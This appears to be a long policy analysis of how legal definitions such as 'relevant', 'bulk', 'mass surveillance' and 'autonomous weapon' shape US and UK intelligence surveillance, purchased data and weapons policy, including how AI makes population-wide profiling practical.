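Compliance has improved since then. The agencies' fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports a 94 per cent fall in the FBI's US-person searches between 2022 and 2025. In March 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed audits of 19,364 searches and found that 171 (0.9 per cent) had failed the standard, compared with about 4.2 per cent in the audits it considered a year earlier. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that widespread improper searching for Americans appeared to have ended and that most remaining errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes (Roll Call, *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702*, 2025).

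But the inspector general relied on oversight reports from the FBI and the Justice Department, and auditors can review only what a system records as a search. One FBI system had an "advanced filter function" that let a user select a case file, see a list of people in contact with the targets, pick one and read that person's messages. The Justice Department investigated whether this was a query or a way to sort earlier results. It told the court in February 2025 that picking a person did run a new query, with that person's account as the search term.

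That seems the obvious answer under the FBI's own definition. The FBI may not have meant to evade anything, since "filter" is a natural name for a drop-down menu. But the Brennan Center points out that the FBI did not count these searches, record reasons for them, or get the approvals that the 2024 act required. The FBI has switched off the tool, but the Justice Department told the court that it lacked the historical data to determine whether the searches were proper. The FBI's total of 5,518 for 2024 is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and the good audit results don't cover those searches.

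The March 2025 opinion describes a similar problem at the NSA, where analysts could search Section 702 data using selectors that the agency had tasked under Executive Order 12333. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The government conceded this but argued that its internal policies kept the NSA's work close enough to the FISA definition for the searches to comply. The court did not think the information it had received fully supported that conclusion and asked for more.

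Other failures did not involve definitions. A coding error stopped an FBI system from deleting more than 72 million old items from several FISA programmes. Staff opened 130,514 items after they were due for deletion. In late 2024 the NSA also reported 889 cases late, most of which involved someone using a tasked account inside the United States or conflicting information about a target's location that the NSA could not resolve.

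The court approved the programme anyway, with extra reporting requirements. It had, however, refused the first version of the drugs certification a month earlier because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not explicitly require information about Americans to be necessary, and not merely related, to foreign intelligence. The evidence for the agencies' claim of control is fairly strong for searches that their systems label as searches, but much weaker for tools with other names.

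### The 2026 expiry

On 17 March 2026 the court approved the programme for another year in an opinion that the administration has kept secret. The American Prospect (2026) cites a New York Times report that the judge objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages. According to press accounts summarised by the Brennan Center, the FBI was using another filter much like the one it had switched off, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. If these accounts are right, the counts for 2025 are also incomplete. In a letter to fellow senators, Wyden (2026) described the opinion's findings as "serious abuses" that affect Americans' rights. He gave the details in a separate classified letter.

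Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April. House Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, but both failed. Congress then extended the statute to 30 April, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 30 April, Congress passed a second extension, to 12 June, with a House vote of 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

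Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reports that in early June some Senate Republicans who wanted changes to the programme helped block a renewal bill on a procedural vote. The House then failed to pass another short extension, and the authority lapsed. Accounts differ on the main cause. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill, while CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* emphasises Democratic opposition after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies.

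The surveillance continues under the court's March approval. In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Warner, were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress began. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms, and told Sledge he had never felt so close to achieving them.

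## "Relevant" records and the phone-records programme

Under Section 702, the NSA gets Americans' messages because they were in contact with a foreign target. Until late 2015, it also received records of most Americans' phone calls, whether or not a foreigner was on the line. The government justified this with its reading of the word "relevant" in Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

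Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things", including records. The FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that these were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". A threat assessment is an early inquiry that agents can open without particular facts to justify it. A 1998 version of the law had required specific facts giving reason to believe the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Congress dropped that requirement in 2001, and by 2006 relevance was the main limit left.

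According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 the collection ran under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which required certain phone companies to send the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records showed the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said.

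The NSA could keep the records for five years. Before an analyst searched for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then look at every number in contact with the first one, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had been in touch with 100 others, these three "hops" would include about a million numbers.

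### How every call became relevant

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the programme for seven years before a judge wrote an opinion explaining why the records were relevant. Judge Claire Eagan did so in the *Amended Memorandum Opinion* (2013), almost three months after the Snowden leaks began.

Congress had not defined "relevant", so Eagan gave the word its ordinary meaning, under which information is relevant if it has some bearing on an investigation. She considered this a low standard. A comparable law for criminal cases requires "specific and articulable facts" and records that are "material" as well as relevant, but Congress had put neither requirement in Section 215.

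Eagan's decisive argument was that terrorists use telephones, so some of their calls must be in the companies' records. Nobody can tell which ones until the NSA has gathered the records and searched them for a suspicious number. If the NSA waited until it had a number before requesting records, it would lose most of that number's past connections. The search tool therefore needs the whole set, and so "the whole production is relevant to the ongoing investigation out of necessity". She added that the restrictions on searching, keeping and sharing the records made up for the low standard. Phone companies could also challenge an order in court, though none ever had.

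The administration had published its own defence three weeks earlier, in the U.S. Government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013). As the board describes it, this white paper treated "relevant" as a technical legal term. In lawsuits and grand-jury investigations, one side can demand large sets of documents as "relevant" in order to find a few useful ones, and the government argued that Congress had adopted that meaning. The court had relied on the word's ordinary meaning, but both concluded that nearly every call record qualified, which would probably have surprised a legislator who had read the statute with either meaning in mind.

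### The board and the appeals court

The board rejected both arguments in January 2014, by three votes to two. It called the court's reasoning circular. If records become relevant because the government has a tool that works by searching all of them, then "relevant" would cover more records each time an agency acquired a better search tool. The same reasoning would also cover everyone's bank, hotel and library records, because terrorists use those services too.

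The board accepted that courts interpret "relevant" broadly when one party demands documents from another. But in every case the government cited, something about the particular dispute limited the demand, while the NSA could point only to the fact that terrorists use phones. For example, an investigator who suspects a doctor of fraud can ask for that doctor's files, including many that turn out to show no fraud. In one patent case a judge ordered the telecoms company Sprint to hand over an entire database, including irrelevant material, but only because it was unclear whether Sprint's earlier extracts were complete.

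The board gave three other grounds. The records had no connection to a specific FBI investigation when the NSA received them. The companies had to supply new records every day, while the statute covered records they already had. Section 215 allowed only the FBI to obtain records, not the NSA. The board also found no instance in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

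But it could only advise. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2014), a judge granted another application, submitted that June, and called Eagan's reasons "sound".

The American Civil Liberties Union had meanwhile sued. On 7 May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit unanimously held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. They agreed with the government that Congress had borrowed the generous standard for grand-jury subpoenas, under which courts had approved some very broad demands. One such demand covered all money-order applications above $1,000 that Western Union's main agent in Kansas City had handled over more than two years. But the facts of the investigation or a time limit had restricted every such demand, whereas the phone-records orders had no foreseeable end and covered people with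 no suspected link to anyone under investigation.

The judges also pointed out that the statute required records to be relevant to "an authorized investigation". In its applications, the government listed several terrorist organisations and declared the records relevant to the investigations of all of them. The judges thought this treated counterterrorism as one enormous investigation, which made the phrase meaningless. It also defeated the purpose of the ban on using Section 215 for threat assessments, which are inquiries that have a reason but no firm facts. If the FBI could not demand records for those, it made little sense to let the NSA collect them before there was any inquiry at all.

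The Second Circuit did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and it did not order an immediate stop, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks. Judge Sack noted in a separate opinion that Congress could in effect overrule the decision by changing the statute.

### Seven years without an objection

The government and Eagan also argued that Congress had already approved the reading. Courts presume that legislators who renew a law without changing it know how judges have interpreted it and accept that interpretation. Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, while the programme was running.

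Eagan relied on a classified report that the executive branch sent to both intelligence committees in February 2011. The report said plainly that the orders covered "substantially all" of the calls the companies handled. The accompanying letters proposed making the report available to every member of Congress. Eagan concluded that each member had known about the programme or had the opportunity to know, and she thought it unnecessary to ask how many had used that opportunity.

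The appeals court looked at who had received the report. The Senate committee shared it with other senators, but the House committee did not share it with non-members in 2011, so most representatives voted without the opportunity Eagan described. In 2010 members of both chambers could read a similar paper, but only in secure rooms, and they could not bring their staff or discuss the programme with them afterwards. Nobody outside government could point out that the legal argument was weak, because no opinion authorising the programme was public before 2013. When Clapper told Wyden in March of that year that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans, the programme was in its seventh year under the surveillance court.

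*On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) points out that even before the leaks, news organisations had reported bulk collection of phone records and litigants had fought over it. But a legislator who suspected the collection existed still couldn't debate the reading of "relevant" that was supposed to permit it. The board thought the government should have said publicly, when the law came up for renewal, that it meant to use Section 215 for bulk collection. That would have told terrorists something about the NSA's methods, which is a real drawback.

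There is a fairly good case that the government's reading was an honest mistake. The government had moved the programme from the president's sole authority to a court's supervision, and told the court and the committees what it was doing. Several judges agreed with its reading, including a federal district judge in New York who had heard the ACLU's side. The board found that officials had acted in good faith. But for years no opposing party argued against that reading in court. The appeals court suggested that it may have reached a different conclusion from the surveillance court partly because it had heard both sides.

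### The "specific selection term"

Congress responded within a month with the *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015*, which became law on 2 June. The act left "relevant" undefined and added a separate requirement that every application name a "specific selection term" as the basis for the records it sought. For most records, the term had to single out "a person, account, address, or personal device", though the act also accepted any other "specific identifier". The government also had to use the term to limit the request "to the greatest extent reasonably practicable", consistent with the request's purpose.

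The act then listed terms that don't count on their own: a broad area, such as a state, city, zip code or area code, and the name of a phone or internet company, unless the company was itself under investigation. These exclusions rule out the obvious ways to rebuild the old programme, such as calling "Verizon" a specific term. They are probably the best part of the drafting, because a lawyer can't easily argue around an explicit example of a result the definition must never produce.

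For other records, the general definition is looser. FISA's definition of a "person" includes companies, and the exclusions mention communications and computing providers but not banks or hotel chains. A request for everything held by one bank would still have to be as narrow as "reasonably practicable", but how narrow that is depends on the request's purpose. If the purpose is to run a tool that needs every record, the same circular argument applies again. A judge could still reject such a request because the listed exclusions are only examples, but the text is inconclusive.

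Congress closed that gap for daily call records. The term had to identify "an individual, account, or personal device", and the definition had no catch-all and did not mention companies. Before the companies handed over any records, the government also had to satisfy a judge that there was a reasonable, articulable suspicion linking the term to international terrorism. Under the old programme, NSA officials had made that judgement themselves, when the agency already held everyone's records.

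The surveillance blog emptywheel (2015) quotes the House committee's report as saying that the changes "restore meaningful limits" to the relevance requirement. The blog's author was unconvinced, because the bill used the intelligence agencies' meaning of "bulk", which is roughly "everything". A ban on bulk collection therefore promised only that the government wouldn't collect everything.

The act also addressed secret interpretations of the law. The Congressional Research Service's *USA FREEDOM Act Reinstates Expired USA PATRIOT Act Provisions* describes a duty to publish, with redactions, any surveillance court opinion containing a significant interpretation of law. The act specifically mentions new readings of "specific selection term". Congress evidently expected someone to try to stretch the phrase and wanted to know if that happened. The act also created the court's outside advisers.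 Publication still depends on the executive branch, which missed a legal deadline for releasing one opinion in 2026.

### What a narrow term let in

The act also required yearly statistics. Just Security's *Intel Community's Annual Transparency Report Raises Questions* gives the number of orders and targets for 2016 and 2017, and ABC30, a television station, gives the exact number of records. The 2018 figures are from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The last row shows the number of records per target.

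| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| Estimated targets | 42 | 40 | 11 |
| Call records received | 151,230,968 | 534,396,285 | 434,238,543 |
| Records per target | about 3.6 million | about 13.4 million | about 39.5 million |

The NSA could get these numbers without stretching the definition. The law required each order to start from a specific term, but it allowed two hops. The companies produced the records of the suspect's phone, then the records of every number in that first set. If the suspect had called a busy pizza shop, the second set might include the calls of everyone else who ordered there. If one phone had been in touch with 300 numbers, and each of those had 10,000 records, the NSA would receive about three million records from a single term. An order could run for 180 days, with extensions, and also covered calls made before the application.

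The totals count records, not people, and SC Magazine's *NSA collected 530 million calls and texts in 2017* notes that they include foreign numbers and may include duplicates. A spokesman for the Director of National Intelligence attributed the rise in 2017 to yearly changes in the number of approved terms and in how much data the companies kept. Even the 2017 total comes to fewer than two records per US resident for the year, so the programme was much smaller than the one it replaced. Still, because Congress had carefully defined where a search could start but let it extend widely from there, someone who heard that the NSA had 11 targets in 2018 would be unlikely to guess that it had received 434 million records.

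### Shutdown and lapse

The new programme failed for technical reasons. The definition of a permitted record was clear enough, but the systems that carried the records could not apply it reliably. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had acquired under the act since 2015. Analysts had noticed irregularities in the data from phone companies, and the agency had received some records it had no authority to hold and could not separate from the lawful ones. The companies sent it more unauthorised records that October, but the public learned of this only in 2019, from documents the ACLU obtained through a lawsuit.

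The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019. Its value had probably been falling anyway. In a later report on the new programme, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board described a widely documented shift from telephone calls to more secure communication, and cited research on how terrorist groups had reacted to the Snowden leaks. The administration nevertheless asked Congress in August 2019 to make the authority permanent.

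Congress extended it for three months instead, and it lapsed on 15 March 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. Investigations already under way could continue under the expired rules. For new ones, the law reverted to its pre-Patriot Act version, which does not use the word "relevant" and requires specific facts linking the records to a foreign power or its agent.

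## "Bulk" surveillance, "mass" surveillance and purchased data

The USA FREEDOM Act ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but the United States and Britain still collect other data in bulk, much of it from international communications. Officials in both countries freely use the word "bulk" but reject "mass surveillance", the term campaigners use for many of the same programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI used that term to name a red line in 2026. If bulk collection is not mass surveillance, a ban on mass surveillance may not cover it.

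### Two definitions of "bulk"

President Obama's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), usually known as PPD-28, defines bulk collection in a footnote as the authorised collection of large quantities of data that, for technical or operational reasons, are collected "without the use of discriminants". A discriminant is a test for which items to keep, such as whether a message contains a particular email address. The directive gives "specific identifiers" and "selection terms" as examples but doesn't define the word.

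The label mattered because agencies could use bulk data only against six kinds of threat: espionage and other hostile acts by foreign powers, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, threats to US or allied personnel, and international crime. That list did not apply to data collected with a discriminant, although all collection had to be "as tailored as feasible". The footnote also exempted data that an agency acquired temporarily to carry out targeted collection.

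The directive asked whether software could replace bulk collection with targeted collection. To answer that, a committee of scientists first had to define "bulk". Its report, the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), rejected the official definition as inconsistent with the word's plain meaning. It instead defined collection as bulk if "a significant portion" of the stored data is not associated with current targets, regardless of the total amount stored.

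The committee used Syria to show the difference. Suppose an agency taps a cable that carries ten million call records a day and keeps every call to or from Syria. It stores 200,000 records, of which 1,000 involve a known target. This is targeted collection under the directive because the agency used a discriminant, so the list of six threats doesn't apply. The committee's definition would make it bulk collection, because 99.5 per cent of the stored records don't involve a known target. If the agency had instead stored everything from a cable that carried only those Syrian calls, it would hold the same 200,000 records, but they would count as bulk under the directive.

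| What the agency stores | PPD-28 | National Research Council |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to or from Syria, which a filter picks out of a mixed cable | Targeted | Bulk |
| Everything on a cable that carries only Syrian calls, with no filter | Bulk | Bulk |
| Everything on one suspect's line, with no filter | Bulk | Targeted |
| Emails to or from one suspect's address | Targeted | Targeted |

The third row is a little unfair to the directive, whose definition of "bulk" also requires "large quantities". A government lawyer could also argue that a whole country is not a "specific identifier". But the directive has no list of excluded terms like the one in the USA FREEDOM Act. Machtiger (2021) argues in *Fixing PPD-28* that the directive's distinction between bulk and targeted collection still allowed collection on a massive scale.

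The committee's definition has its own weakness because someone must decide what portion is "significant", and the committee admitted that no clear line exists. An agency could also lower the portion by designating more targets. The committee did not oppose bulk collection. It concluded that no software could fully replace stored records for tracing a new suspect's past contacts, a point Judge Eagan had also made.

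In 2022 President Biden revoked most of the directive and issued Executive Order 14086, which the NSA incorporated into its own rules in June 2023. The order also defines bulk collection as collection without discriminants.

### The British case against the word "mass"

*Privacy and Security* (2015) describes how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, intercepts internet traffic from fibre-optic cables. It reports an investigation by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee after the Snowden leaks, for which the nine members had access to secret material. The internet's cables carry about 100,000 channels, called "bearers", and GCHQ chooses a small share of them. On those bearers, one system compares passing traffic with a list of identifiers of known targets and keeps the matches. Another system looks for more complicated patterns on fewer bearers. It discards most of the traffic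 by rule, then keeps the rest and searches it. Analysts can open only the items those searches return.

The committee accepted the word "bulk" because vast numbers of messages cross even a few bearers. It rejected "blanket" because GCHQ reaches only a small part of the internet, and "indiscriminate" because GCHQ applies filters. It also said that blanket surveillance would be unlawful, so the choice of word mattered legally.

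This reasoning sets the bar for "blanket" very high, since hardly any agency could intercept nearly all of the world's internet traffic. Even a small share of that traffic can include messages from millions of people, and outsiders can't judge how small the intercepted share is because the published report blacks out the percentages. Statewatch's *Parliamentary report recommends new law for security agencies* quotes the campaign group Privacy International, which responded that a parliamentary committee was telling citizens that they lived in a surveillance state "and that all is well".

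The disagreement went beyond vocabulary. Four campaign groups told the committee that GCHQ intruded on people's privacy as soon as it collected their messages, even if no person or computer looked at the content. When members asked, the groups' witnesses said they would oppose bulk interception even if it had prevented terrorist attacks. The committee thought few members of the public would agree. It held that the agencies needed bulk methods to discover unknown threats, and that what mattered most was which messages they then examined.

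The government then introduced a bill to put these powers on a clear legal footing, and asked David Anderson, its independent reviewer of terrorism laws, to examine the operational case for four of them. Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, pointed out that the bill used the word "bulk" without defining it. Under a broad definition, which he associated with campaign groups and which follows the National Research Council's, a power is a bulk power if it gives the authorities access to a lot of data about people who are not targets, whether the government or a company stores the data. The bill followed a narrower definition that covered only data the government acquires itself, so an order making every phone company keep its customers' records for the police was not a bulk power.

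Anderson noticed the same narrow usage of "bulk" in the United States, where people described the USA FREEDOM Act as a move away from bulk. He warned readers to bear the narrow meaning in mind, because phone companies still held the call records.

On either definition, Anderson wrote, collecting data in bulk "does not equate to so-called 'mass surveillance'", because any decent legal system has safeguards against indiscriminate or unjustified access to the data. This usage is defensible, but if "mass surveillance" means surveillance without safeguards, almost no programme that a democratic government admits to would count, however many people's data it holds. A contract that bans "mass surveillance" may therefore not require such a government to give up anything.

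Anderson found a proven operational case for three of the powers and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" one for the fourth, hacking equipment in bulk. Liberty (2016), another campaign group, objected that he had shown only that the powers were useful, not that they were necessary. But Anderson had asked whether other methods could have achieved the same results, though his terms of reference left Parliament to decide whether the powers were proportionate.

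Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act later in 2016. The act openly authorises the bulk powers and requires both a minister and a judge to approve a warrant, which the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) calls a "double lock". Britain kept bulk collection and did not accept the word "mass", but it moved part of the decision outside the government.

### The European courts

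Campaigners challenged the older British rules at the European Court of Human Rights. The British government conceded that it had interfered with their privacy, but argued that any meaningful interference could have occurred only when GCHQ selected messages for examination. This resembles James Clapper's library analogy, in which the NSA has not "collected" a book until it takes it off the shelf.

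In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to privacy applies at every stage of bulk interception. It identified four stages: intercepting and first storing the data, applying selectors to it, having an analyst examine it, and keeping or sharing the results. Intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is not a particularly serious interference, but the interference becomes more serious as the process goes on. Storing personal data is an interference even if the data is in a coded form that only a computer can read. The court also doubted that data about communications is less sensitive than their content, because in bulk it can "paint an intimate picture of a person" by showing their movements, browsing and contacts.

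The court held that governments may use bulk interception against serious threats if they provide safeguards from start to finish. The British rules failed for three reasons: nobody independent of the government authorised the interception, warrant applications did not state the categories of selectors, and GCHQ did not need prior internal approval to use selectors linked to an individual. Voorhoof (2021) notes in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that the 2016 act had replaced those rules by the time of the ruling.

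Both sides could describe the result in their own words. Big Brother Watch, one of the campaigners, titled its announcement *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe’s highest human rights court* (2021). The court said in its press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), that "some aspects" of the regime were contrary to the Convention. The court's approach has the advantage that a government must justify each stage of its programme, whatever label it uses.

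In October 2020, in a case that Privacy International brought against Britain, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law forbids states to make telecoms companies hand over traffic and location data to intelligence agencies by "general and indiscriminate transmission". The court considered the transfer indiscriminate because it covered people with no link, even a remote one, to a threat. The British parliamentary committee had used a different test, denying that GCHQ's interception was indiscriminate on the grounds that GCHQ filtered what it took. In a companion ruling, however, the court let states order companies to retain everyone's data for a limited time in the face of a serious and genuine threat to national security, subject to independent review.

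The court had also ruled on PPD-28 that July, when it struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. One reason was that the US rules did not limit bulk collection clearly and precisely enough. The United States responded with Executive Order 14086. Just Security's *The Biden Administration’s SIGINT Executive Order, Part I* doubted that the order would satisfy the court, because it expressly allows bulk collection and restricts the purposes of surveillance rather than whom an agency may target. A lower EU court nevertheless rejected a challenge to the replacement agreement in September 2025.

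### What the agencies buy

None of these arguments directly addresses data that an agency buys. Phone apps, websites, cars and credit bureaus record where people go and what they do, and data brokers combine and sell the records. The official term for this data is "commercially available information".

The most detailed recent account comes from critics. In a court brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), list purchases by the military, the FBI, the tax service and the immigration agencies, among others. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The groups are advocates, but much of their evidence comes from letters and memos by the agencies themselves. These are some of the purchases:

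- The DIA bought location data from smartphones, including phones in the United States. It keeps the US data in a separate database, and staff can search it with internal approval alone.
- US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X. A user can draw a shape on a map, see the tracked devices inside it, and follow one of them to see where else it has been.
- Military customers bought location data from X-Mode, a company that paid developers to put its code in their apps, among them a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.
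- The NSA, the DIA and three other parts of the Defense Department bought "netflow" records, which log internet traffic and can reveal which websites a person visits.

Customs and Border Protection has acknowledged a programme that tracked phones with data from the systems that choose online advertisements, according to Techdirt.

Such datasets usually cover everyone who used a product, so a buyer gets Americans' data along with foreigners'. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of Special Operations Command buying location data for users of a prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, and could still truthfully say that it had not been looking for them.

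British agencies hold similar collections, which they call "bulk personal datasets". They did not admit this publicly until the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's report in 2015. No statute limited how they acquired, kept or shared the datasets, and none of the agencies could tell the committee how much information about British citizens the datasets contained. The agencies considered that the main intrusion occurred when someone searched a dataset. The committee later welcomed the explicit authorisation for the datasets in the draft of the 2016 act (Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, 2016). The United States has no equivalent statute for purchased data.

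### Why the agencies say they need no warrant

The main federal law on stored data, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, requires the government to use a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain records from companies that provide communications or computing services. The law doesn't cover purchases from data brokers, because brokers don't provide those services and a purchase isn't a demand. The Defense Department says its purchases also fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

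In two cases in the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect some records people share with a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it limited that rule, holding that the government needs a warrant to demand seven days of a phone's location history from a phone company. The Court was concerned that police could cheaply reconstruct anyone's past movements from a database that covered everybody.

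A database of phone locations bought from a broker can reveal much the same things as the phone company records in *Carpenter*, but the agencies think the decision doesn't apply to it. The DIA called the decision "narrow" and noted that it did not address purchases or national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has also described arguments that some purchases differ in relevant ways from the facts of *Carpenter*, that intelligence work may qualify as a "special need" that requires no warrant, and that a seller can consent to the sale on its own authority when the people concerned are not there to object.

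The agencies' best argument is probably that a purchase compels nobody. A marketing firm or a foreign government could buy the same file, and it would be odd if only the US government had to ask a judge first. But a marketing firm can't arrest anyone, and the court in *Carpenter* was troubled by how much the records revealed. The agencies' argument about consent seems the weakest, since few people know that a broker has their data. Laperruque says that the executive branch has never published its full legal rationale, despite years of questions from Congress, and that no independent court has ruled on the purchases.

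Limits on purchased data also depend on definitions. The Defense Department's 2016 intelligence manual, which corrected the definition of "collected", lets agencies intentionally collect "publicly available" information about US persons if they reasonably believe it necessary for their work. This includes information the public can get "by subscription or purchase". Most readers would take "publicly available" to mean a newspaper or an open website, not a record of which phones were at which address overnight. PPD-28's limits on bulk data covered only "nonpublicly available" signals intelligence, so they probably never applied to purchased data.

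### The 2022 report and what followed

A panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence finished a study of purchased data in January 2022, and the Director's office released it in June 2023. In passages quoted by the ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology, the panel wrote that such data increases the government's power and "can be misused to pry into private lives". It also wrote that the government would never have been allowed to force billions of people to carry tracking devices or keep perfect records of what they read, yet smartphones and web tracking have had that effect. These statements are better evidence coming from the agencies' own advisers than they would be from a campaign group.

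In 2024 the Director's office issued a policy framework that instructs the intelligence agencies to limit their collection of sensitive personal data "to the maximum extent feasible", but only as far as is consistent with their mission or administrative needs. The agencies decide what their missions need, so this qualifier removes much of the limit's force. The framework may still improve how agencies handle the data they buy, but it doesn't require review by a judge.

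Congress has come close to doing so. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on the bill. Proposals to reform Section 702 have included similar bans, but Congress has not passed those either. When the two groups filed their brief in March 2026, no federal statute forbade the purchases.

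### What AI changes

Brokers sold profiles of individuals long before agencies had language models, and an analyst with enough time could already compile one from separate datasets. AI reduces the work enough to make profiling everyone practical.

An agency might buy location records for ten million phones, with no names attached. A phone's location at night is probably its owner's home, and its location on weekdays is probably an office or a school. Property records can link the home address to a name. The agency can then add purchased browsing records and public social media posts to learn about the person's health, religion, politics and friends. A federal appeals court observed in 2021 that a few points of location history are almost always enough to identify someone. Each purchase may be lawful, and each file may seem fairly harmless by itself.

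An analyst might need days to study the data from one phone, so studying ten million phones was never practical, and that protected people even where the law did not. Language models can read records in many formats and write up the result, so an agency can now search the whole population for people who fit a description. Customs and Border Protection already uses software to study drivers' travel patterns and flag "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop. The Pentagon's reported wish to analyse purchased data became central to its dispute with Anthropic.

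The profiles can also be wrong. According to the brief, police in the United States have wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after facial recognition software misidentified them. Wolfie Christl, a researcher cited in Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026), warns that opaque AI systems can magnify the harm from errors and bias in purchased data. If a model links someone to the wrong phone, that person would find it hard to correct the mistake because nobody has to tell them about the profile.

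The agencies reply that holding data about many people is not the same as watching them, because nearly all of it is deleted unread. The National Research Council understood from its briefings that analysts never look at most of the data they incidentally acquire about Americans, because their searches don't return it. The British committee stressed that only "a tiny fraction" of what GCHQ collects is "ever seen by human eyes". This is a strong argument, since someone whose record lies untouched in a database has lost much less privacy than someone an officer is following.

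But part of the reassurance came from a shortage of staff. The committee found that GCHQ lacked the resources to read even all the messages it knew related to its targets. A model can read everything an agency stores, so the protection now depends on the rules for searching, many of which were written with a human reader in mind. The European Court of Human Rights' approach is better suited to this, because it requires the strongest safeguards wherever an agency analyses information about a particular person, as well as where an analyst reads the content.

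Suppose a model scores all ten million phone owners for signs of extremism and shows an analyst the fifty with the highest scores. By the British committee's way of counting, the agency has examined fifty people, although the model has assessed ten million.

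## "Autonomous weapon" and "human control" in weapons policy

Governments widely agree that people should keep control over weapons, but they disagree about which weapons are autonomous and how much control is enough. When software finds targets and officers approve them, the officers make the final decision, but the software has already done most of the selection. The same problem arises when an analyst reviews fifty people whom a model has picked out of ten million.

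No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each government both writes and interprets its own limits. A government can define autonomous weapons so narrowly that no real weapon qualifies, as Britain and China have done. It can also define them broadly but require a kind of human control that almost any weapon could satisfy. The United States defines them broadly, and its standard of control is loose enough to raise the concern that almost any weapon could meet it.

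### Three definitions

In 2011, British military doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level intent and direction". Such a system would perceive its surroundings, weigh alternatives and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The doctrine classed a machine that only followed programmed rules, however complicated, as "automated". The 2017 edition kept the definition and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

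That promise restricted Britain very little. No machine in 2017 understood a commander's intent, so the armed forces could have kept the promise and still bought a drone that hunted for tanks and attacked them unaided. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI noted that the definition differed from those of most other governments and asked for a change. The Ministry of Defence declined. It later stopped relying on the old wording but did not replace it, and in 2023 another Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition.

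The British definition may have been innocent at first. Engineers do distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones, and the definition was written for officers who operated drones. It became a problem when the government used it to reassure people worried about killer robots. The definition would also cover more today than in 2017, because AI models can now interpret loosely worded instructions and plan how to carry them out.

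China set out its view in April 2018, in a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It gave five basic characteristics:

- a payload that is sufficient to kill
- no human intervention or control at any point in the task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- the ability to learn and to expand its functions beyond what people expect

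An army has little use for a weapon it can't stop, and a weapon that kills regardless of the target would violate the existing duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. A ban that applied only to weapons with all five characteristics would therefore forbid something that is already illegal and that hardly anyone wants. At the same talks, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. The paper said its list was not exhaustive, and a ban on the worst weapons might be a reasonable first step if it didn't imply that everything else was acceptable. But in 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones, and it described the unacceptable kind with much the same list.

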